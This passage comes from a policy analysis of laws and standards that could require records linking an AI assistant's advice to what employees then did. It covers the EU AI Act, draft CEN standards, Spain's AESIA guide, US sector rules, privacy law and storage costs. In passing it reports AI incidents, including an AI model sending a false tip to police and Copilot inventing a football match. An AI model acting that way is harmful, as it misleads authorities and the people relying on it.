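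Article 12 explicitly requires a record of human involvement in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Article 14(5) forbids a deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Under Article 12, the log must identify the people who verified the result. Legislators would have had little reason to add this requirement for one kind of system if Article 12 already imposed it on all of them. Even for these systems, the minimum log contents include who checked the match but not what they did next.

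On the most defensible reading, Article 12 can cover an employee's response inside the AI system, such as rejecting a ranking or clicking "invite", if the risk assessment makes that response relevant. It probably doesn't cover a decision made in another program or by phone, so the broader interaction-trace record would go beyond what the Act requires.

### The draft European standards

Technical standards could settle some of this. When the EU publishes a standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a provider following it has met the corresponding part of the Act. Most providers will therefore log what the standard specifies and have little reason to log more. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality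 management.

The draft European standard on logging is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's catalogue lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Smith explains that it builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, whose draft allows logs to include some human interventions. The European draft connects that work to the Act's requirements.

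The draft defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly than someone investigating bad advice would want. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct "how the system was functioning" and to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An assistant could pass these checks even if it recommended too much access after reading an outdated wiki page.

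Its examples of events are similarly technical and include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. However, its general definition of an event is broad enough to include a chain of causes, and even an expected change that does not happen. Under that definition, a provider could record that a required review of a ranking never took place. The draft also has a clause on events that help deployers monitor the system, and a requirement to record accepted and rejected recommendations would fit naturally there.

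The draft goes further than the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could matter in hiring, where an applicant may learn only years later that a tool treated people like them unfairly. It would help less with the exposed file store, because the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Exposing employees' medical files might qualify, but losing a trade secret would not.

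A companion draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a section on testing for automation bias. The list also includes retrospective review, which would be difficult without some record of what people did with the output. DIN says the public comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026.

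### Spain's guide to record-keeping

Spain's official guide comes closer to a linked record than either the Act or the draft standard. AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency, published it to give providers and deployers practical help until the standards are ready (AESIA, 2025). The December 2025 version is not legally binding, and AESIA said it would update the guide once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus.

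One of its examples is an AI system that evaluates employees for promotion. The suggested record contains:

- the time of each action and the user who performed it;
- the candidate's profile, including experience and skills;
- the result of each assessment, with scores and the assessors' comments;
- any action taken in response, such as a promotion, and the justification for it;
- alerts about discriminatory patterns.

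An investigator with this record could see that the system gave a candidate 82 out of 100, that a manager promoted someone who scored 70, and why the manager did so. The first and fourth items cover what people did with the AI system's output, which goes beyond how the system functioned. AESIA also lists "relationships with other records" among the usual contents of a log entry, and these could include the promotion's identifier in the personnel system.

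The insulin-delivery system in the guide's example records the dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after it, so it captures even the outcome. Outcomes are easier to record when the device itself delivers the dose. In an office, the equivalent information is often spread across several programs, as it was for the administrator.

AESIA presents these as examples, and each organisation has to choose its own records. Still, the guide shows that a public authority can read the Act's record-keeping duties as allowing records of the human decision.

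### US rules that come closer

The US has no general equivalent of Article 12, but some sector rules predate it or are more specific about who gave advice and what happened next.

In health care, the federal certification rule for electronic health records, published in January 2024, comes close to requiring records of individual recommendations. Certified software must let users give feedback on certain decision-support interventions, such as a warning that two drugs interact. It must also be able to export the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. If a doctor dismisses the warning and prescribes both drugs, the export can show both the warning and the doctor's response.

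The feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" interventions, which follow rules written from medical knowledge. It excludes predictive interventions, which derive their output from training data, and an assistant built on a language model is much closer to that kind. The rule also requires the developer to build the feedback function but sets no period for which a hospital must keep the data. In December 2025, the health department proposed cutting back the certification programme, including the "model card" information that the rule requires about AI tools. The design is still useful to copy, although the rule is a weak basis for a lasting duty.

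Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 204-2, an investment adviser must keep a memorandum of each order for five years, identifying the person at the firm who recommended the transaction and the person who placed it. The rule was written decades before language models, but it requires what was missing in the backup case, a record of who made the recommendation. However, the memorandum has to identify a person, so if an AI assistant suggests selling a bond and an adviser passes the suggestion to the client, it will name the adviser.

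Brokers have a related duty under Rule 17a-4 to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. If a broker emails an AI-written recommendation to a client, the rule covers the email. It is less clear whether an answer that only the broker read is a "communication". FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, said in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, which leaves firms to work out how the rules apply to each use. A cautious firm would keep the answers that relate to client recommendations.

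In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to document and analyse overrides, cases in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. The agencies said that frequent overrides often mean a model needs revision. The guidance had less on cases in which staff agree with a model, which is where automation bias would appear. It also defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so a paragraph of advice about permissions would fit the definition poorly. Supervisors can revise such guidance without legislation, so a bank has to work from its own supervisor's current edition.

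California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, set the clearest retention period. Employers must keep data from automated-decision systems, along with other personnel records, for four years. The rules cover systems that only help a person decide, so an employer would have to keep a hiring assistant's scores. However, the rules don't expressly require the employer to record which score influenced which decision.

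The table compares the rules. Dates show which version of each text it describes.

| Rule | Who must do what | For how long | Are advice, response and outcome linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers keep automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Advice probably logged; no express link to the response or outcome |
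| AI Act, remote biometric identification (same dates) | The same, plus the match and the people who verified it | At least six months | Output linked to its reviewers, but not to later action |
| AESIA's guide (December 2025, not binding) | Providers and deployers of a promotion system record scores, decisions and reasons | As long as needed, and at least six months | Yes, in the example |
| US health software certification (January 2024; cuts proposed December 2025) | Developers let users export feedback on rule-based interventions | No period set | Advice and response linked; patient's outcome not included |
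| SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers record each order and who recommended it | Five years | Yes for a human's recommendation; AI not mentioned |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers keep business communications | At least three years | No express link |
| US bank guidance (2011, not a statute) | Banks document and analyse overrides | No period set | Advice linked to rejection, but not to acceptance |
| California employment rules (October 2025) | Employers keep automated-decision data and personnel records | Four years | Advice and outcome kept, but no express link |

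A multinational employer could be subject to several of these laws at once. If it uses the same hiring assistant in Madrid and Los Angeles, it might delete the Spanish logs after six months but have to keep the Californian ones for four years. Keeping a linked record for both would probably be simpler than running two systems, although data-protection law limits how long the employer can keep applicants' data.

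### How a regulator could require the records

The quickest way for a regulator to get linked records in the EU is through standards, which may not need a new statute. While prEN 18229-1 is still a draft, CEN could add accepted, changed and rejected recommendations to the events that support deployers' monitoring. Providers would then have a strong incentive to build this function, because following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The change would cover hiring assistants but not IT-support assistants, because a standard can't extend the Act to systems that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk.

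The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the conditions in Article 7 are met. That would be a poor way to deal with the backup case, because it would impose all the high-risk duties on a tool whose main problem is a missing identifier. Advice about a company's own files would also not easily meet the Article 7 test, which is based on health, safety and fundamental rights.

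Supervisory guidance is more flexible than a rule but has less legal force. The SEC could explain how a firm should complete an order memorandum when an AI tool originated the recommendation, for example by naming the adviser as the responsible person and adding the tool's identifier. A bank supervisor could ask for a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides. Supervised firms have good reason to follow such guidance because examiners will ask about it.

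A government department that buys an assistant could use the procurement contract to require the supplier to give each recommendation an identifier, store the answer and its sources for a year, and let the department export them. Large private buyers could ask for the same terms. Such terms suit hosted assistants particularly well because they address the AI Act's loophole for logs that the deployer doesn't control. The buyer would still have to connect its own access-management software.

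For US federal cloud services, FedRAMP could do something similar by filling the blank it has left in AU-3(1) with a recommendation identifier.

Certification bodies can also ask for evidence without any change in the law. For example, if a company has its own rule on checking AI advice, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask for evidence that it follows the rule. The auditor may not ask this of a company that has no such rule.

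### Why limit the duty to consequential decisions?

A duty to link every answer to every action would be out of proportion to the risk. If a company's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, most will concern the wording of an email or the meaning of an error message, and nobody will need to investigate them. If one answer in 100 leads to a change to access rights, payments or live code, a duty limited to those answers would require 1,000 records a day. Employees would also be more likely to complete an extra field truthfully if they saw it only a few times a week.

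The AI Act also limits its duties, but by the tool's intended purpose. This works well for a hiring assistant, which does much the same job every day, but badly for a general assistant, which may correct a spelling mistake and ten minutes later recommend opening the whole file store. For approved tools, it would be better to define the duty by the action that follows a recommendation.

That would also make the duty easier to enforce. The access-management software already registers when someone is granting access to every file, and the payment system registers the size of a transfer. Either can prompt the employee for a recommendation identifier at that moment, whichever assistant they used. A rule that relied on the assistant to identify important advice would miss cases where the model or the person who configured it misjudged the advice's importance.

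Any limit on which decisions companies must record will leave some harm unrecorded. Applications that a recruiter never opens leave no decision to log, and a long series of small purchases can cost more than one large payment. A regulator could treat decisions about people's jobs, pay and access to services as consequential whatever their size, and require companies to record a random sample of the rest. It should not exempt a decision because a human approved it, since the approval hides the assistant's part.

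## What are the costs and risks of keeping these records?

A record that links an assistant's advice to an employee's action also shows what the employee asked and what they didn't know. In June 2026, Meta accidentally gave its staff access to a large store of similar material.

In April, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which collected data to train AI models to use computers the way people do. Software on US employees' laptops recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen content, and at first nobody could opt out. According to an internal security notice on 22 June, anyone in the company had been able to access the program's "employee data across 45,000 hive tables" (a kind of database table). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people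 and performance data". *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reports that Meta rated the exposure Sev 2, one level less serious than the March incident in which an employee followed an AI agent's bad advice.

Meta discovered the internal data leak in its employee-tracking programme on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, but the first fix didn't hold, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, blamed misconfigured access control lists, which determine who can open a table. Meta paused the programme on 22 June and said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned, according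 to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Meta was collecting training data rather than audit records, and it captured far more than a log of AI advice would. But a complete archive of employees' conversations with an assistant would contain many of the same prompts and private remarks. Bosworth had earlier assured worried employees that the data was "tightly controlled", and more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition in May warning of a breach. A company that plans to log AI advice should assume that its access controls may also fail and consider how much the archive would then reveal.

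### Storage is cheap and attention is not

Suppose a company's 10,000 employees each have 40 exchanges a day with an assistant, and each exchange takes up 6 kilobytes. That makes 400,000 exchanges and 2.4 gigabytes a day, or 600 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of text costs about $18 a month.

If software flags 1% of the exchanges and a person spends two minutes on each flagged exchange, the reviews take about 133 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 17 people. At an assumed $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $6,700 a day. Keeping the documents the assistant read might make the archive 100 times larger, but storage would still cost only about $1,800 a month, far less than the reviews.

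Suppose one exchange in 100 contains consequential advice (about access rights, payments or live code), and the company records only those exchanges.

| | Every exchange | Consequential advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Records a day | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Storage a day | 2.4 gigabytes | 24 megabytes |
| Records flagged at 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
| Review time a day | 133 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Records that a leak of one year's archive would expose | 100 million | 1 million |

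The company might want to review more of these records because they carry more risk. Even if it flagged 10% of them, the reviews would take about 13 hours a day. It could also skip routine review and open the records only after an incident, but then it would learn about bad advice only after someone noticed the harm.

Even a smaller log would take about 11 hours a day across the company if employees spend ten seconds entering an identifier for each of the 4,000 daily recommendations. It would also miss harmful advice outside the three categories, such as when Copilot told West Midlands Police about a football match that never took place.

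### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also protects people at work. It requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose (purpose limitation), and to collect only what the purpose requires (data minimisation). Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, recommends applying both principles when generative AI processes personal data.

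In its *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ruled that the insurer ITAS Mutua had kept emails and browsing logs for too long, and fined it €50,000. An investigation that followed a former employee's request for a copy of a work mailbox found that ITAS kept email backups for five years and browsing logs for 12 months. ITAS argued that it only stored the backups offline and had never used them to monitor staff. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What changes for data controllers after the Italian DPA's decision* (2026), the authority rejected the argument about offline storage because storing data counts as processing even if nobody opens it.

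The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an archive of employees' conversations with an assistant. A specific purpose, such as investigating harmful changes to access rights, could justify keeping some of them for some time, but the chance that they may be useful one day could not. The company would also have to tell employees about the archive, which ITAS had failed to do with its backups.

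Purpose limitation matters most when someone finds a new use for the records. A manager might want to rank administrators by how many basic questions they ask, or use software to estimate morale from their prompts. The Italian authority recently issued a warning about AI-based sentiment analysis at work, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026).

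Support tickets are a convenient way to link advice to action, but they can cause trouble if a company keeps them too long. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) describes how the region of Lombardy kept helpdesk logs, with employee identifiers and ticket histories, for nearly ten years. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, considered that far too long.

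An employer has a firmer basis for keeping records when the law requires it to. The AI Act, for example, sets a six-month minimum for certain records from high-risk systems, but no such duty applies to most IT-support assistants. Even where a duty does apply, Conventus Law argues, the ITAS decision leaves an acute tension between long statutory retention periods and the authority's demand for data minimisation.

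### When employees' representatives must agree

In Germany, an employer needs agreement from its works council, the body employees elect to represent them, to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from the employers' association Südwesttextil, says this covers any AI system that makes such monitoring even theoretically possible. A system that records whether a named administrator accepted advice would clearly qualify.

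The association mentions an exception from Hamburg's labour court, which denied a works council this right when employees used ChatGPT through private accounts, whose history an employer normally can't see. A company that keeps recommendation records could hardly rely on the same exception, because it keeps them to review them.

*IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, advises employers to establish which kinds of monitoring a tool makes possible and which of them they intend to use. Its example is Copilot's meeting minutes, which can reveal who said what. An employer could agree with its works council that investigators may open recommendation records after a security incident but that managers may not use them in performance reviews. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) says that the AI Act requires employers to inform the works council before they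 put a high-risk system into use.

Italian law requires a union agreement or official authorisation for some tools that could monitor staff remotely. The authority found that ITAS should have followed this procedure even if it never monitored anyone. Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights* (2026) objects that a 2015 reform exempted the tools people use to do their jobs, and that backups and logs are ordinary parts of those tools. If that argument succeeds, the exemption would probably cover an assistant's built-in history more readily than a separate archive that a company creates to trace decisions.

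These protections can stop a project altogether. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that privacy laws and worker protections prevented Meta from introducing its tracking programme in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that an agreement with employees' representatives cannot override GDPR standards, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice ruling on works agreements*.

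### Records in a dispute

A company that saved an administrator's prompts for security might later want to use them in a lawsuit against the administrator. datenschutz notizen's *Navigating employee email privacy* describes an Italian company that used a backup of a sales agent's emails and access logs in litigation. The company had kept the agent's mailbox for three years after the working relationship ended. The data protection authority fined it €80,000 for breaching the principles of minimisation, proportionality and transparency.

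Employees may want the records too. In the ITAS case, the authority treated every message in an employee's individual account, including messages about work, as that employee's data, and ordered ITAS to hand over the correspondence in full. It rejected ITAS's redactions because the company had not shown that disclosure would cause specific harm. On that reasoning, an administrator dismissed for opening the file store could ask for the conversation in which the company's assistant recommended opening it. Simmons & Simmons consider the decision more demanding than EU case law, which gives people a right to copies of their data but only sometimes to whole documents.

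In the United States, the opposing side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant records, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to suspend their routine deletion. Records that would normally be deleted after 90 days may then be kept for years. A record showing that the assistant warned against a change would help the company if an employee ignored the warning, but hurt it if a manager did.

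### How employees may respond

Employees may avoid a tool if they think their employer is reading what they type. Business Standard reports that the petition against Meta's tracking software gained more than 1,800 signatures, and that employees worried the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Meta responded by letting them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. The reaction is good evidence that employees object to broad collection, but the reports do not measure whether the tracking changed how they worked. Some employees also feared that the data would train their replacements, so a narrower log might provoke a milder reaction.

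An administrator who doesn't want a manager to see a question can ask a chatbot on a private phone, and the company then has no control over any data the administrator pastes in. CSIRO's interviews suggest that unapproved use is already common, but interviews with managers can't show how much unapproved use logging would cause.

A company could test the log's effect by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its offices. Suppose that before the trial, administrators declare that they consulted the assistant for 30% of permission changes. If the share falls to 20% in the offices with the log and stays at 30% in the others, the log has probably reduced declared consultations by a third. The company could then use an anonymous survey to find out whether people had switched tools, stopped asking or just stopped declaring it.

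People who stop asking the assistant questions lose its good advice along with the bad. An administrator who is embarrassed to ask what an error message means may guess wrong. Recording only consequential advice reduces this problem, because a basic question would leave no record unless the answer recommended a change. The saved context can still include the question, so employees need to know what the company keeps.

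Records could also make it easier to blame the employee. After the March incident, Meta's spokesperson said that an engineer who knew better or ran other checks would have avoided it. Amazon attributed one of its outages to user error. If the log entry is "Accepted", a manager may treat that click as proof that the administrator made a free and informed decision. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that a click proves this.

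But the same record can protect the administrator, who would otherwise have only their own word that the approved tool recommended the change. If the record shows that nine of the 14 people who received the advice accepted it, the company will find it hard to blame the incident on one person's carelessness. An employer could promise not to treat accepting an approved tool's advice as misconduct by itself, but it would then need other evidence to discipline someone who really was careless.

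### Limiting the damage

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating logs of AI conversations as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, limited retention and redaction where feasible. Each measure reduces the risk of keeping the records but also makes them harder to use.

Deleting records sooner limits how much a leak can expose, but some evidence will be deleted before anyone needs it. Suppose a company discovers half of its harmful changes within 30 days, and half of the remaining ones in each 30-day period after that. Keeping records for 30 days would preserve the evidence in 50% of cases, 90 days in about 88%, and 180 days in about 98%. Discovery can take months, as it did with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the police. A company could delete most records after 90 days but keep those needed for an open investigation.

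Separate storage reduces the chance that a mistake in the company's general data systems will also expose the AI records. Bosworth had told employees that the tracking programme used the same storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive data. But a separate system costs more to run, and its team could still make the same mistake.

Restricted access stops managers and curious colleagues from browsing the records. The system should also log every time someone opens a record, because Bosworth said after the exposure that Meta needed to "track down every data access and understand it". Restricting access delays investigators, who must first get permission. In the backup case, the security team could still close the file store immediately while it waited for permission to read the conversation.

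The company can redact passwords and personal details before it stores a conversation. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets and may remove facts an investigator needs. For instance, if it replaces every account name with "[removed]", the record may no longer show which account the assistant proposed giving access to.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, encrypts the prompts and answers in the audit data from its own staff's AI assistant, so that nobody, not even a system administrator, can read them "in the clear" (EDPS, 2026). It keeps audit logs for a year. Users can delete their own chat history at any time, and chats marked "Sensitive non-classified" are never saved there. The supervisor can still request information for security investigations and disciplinary proceedings, but EDPS (2026) does not specify who could decrypt a conversation,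 and the text is useless as evidence if nobody can.

A company could instead seal its records and open them only for an investigation. A hash can't do this alone, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the original text. The company would encrypt each record *r*ₙ together with a long random number *s*ₙ, and put only their combined fingerprint in its everyday log:

*c*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *s*ₙ)

Many records are predictable, so without the random number a colleague could guess a record's text, such as "admin-17 accepted full access", compute its fingerprint and look for a match. During an investigation, two keyholders, perhaps one from the security team and one from the works council, would decrypt the record together. They could then recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the text. If the company builds its hash chain from these fingerprints instead of the records, it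 can delete an expired record and its random number without breaking the chain.

Sealing the records also has drawbacks. If the keyholders lose a key, they lose the evidence. Investigators also can't search encrypted text for other people who received the same advice. The company could leave the proposed action and the source readable but seal the names, questions and answers. A search would then return 14 record numbers, and the keyholders would open only those records.
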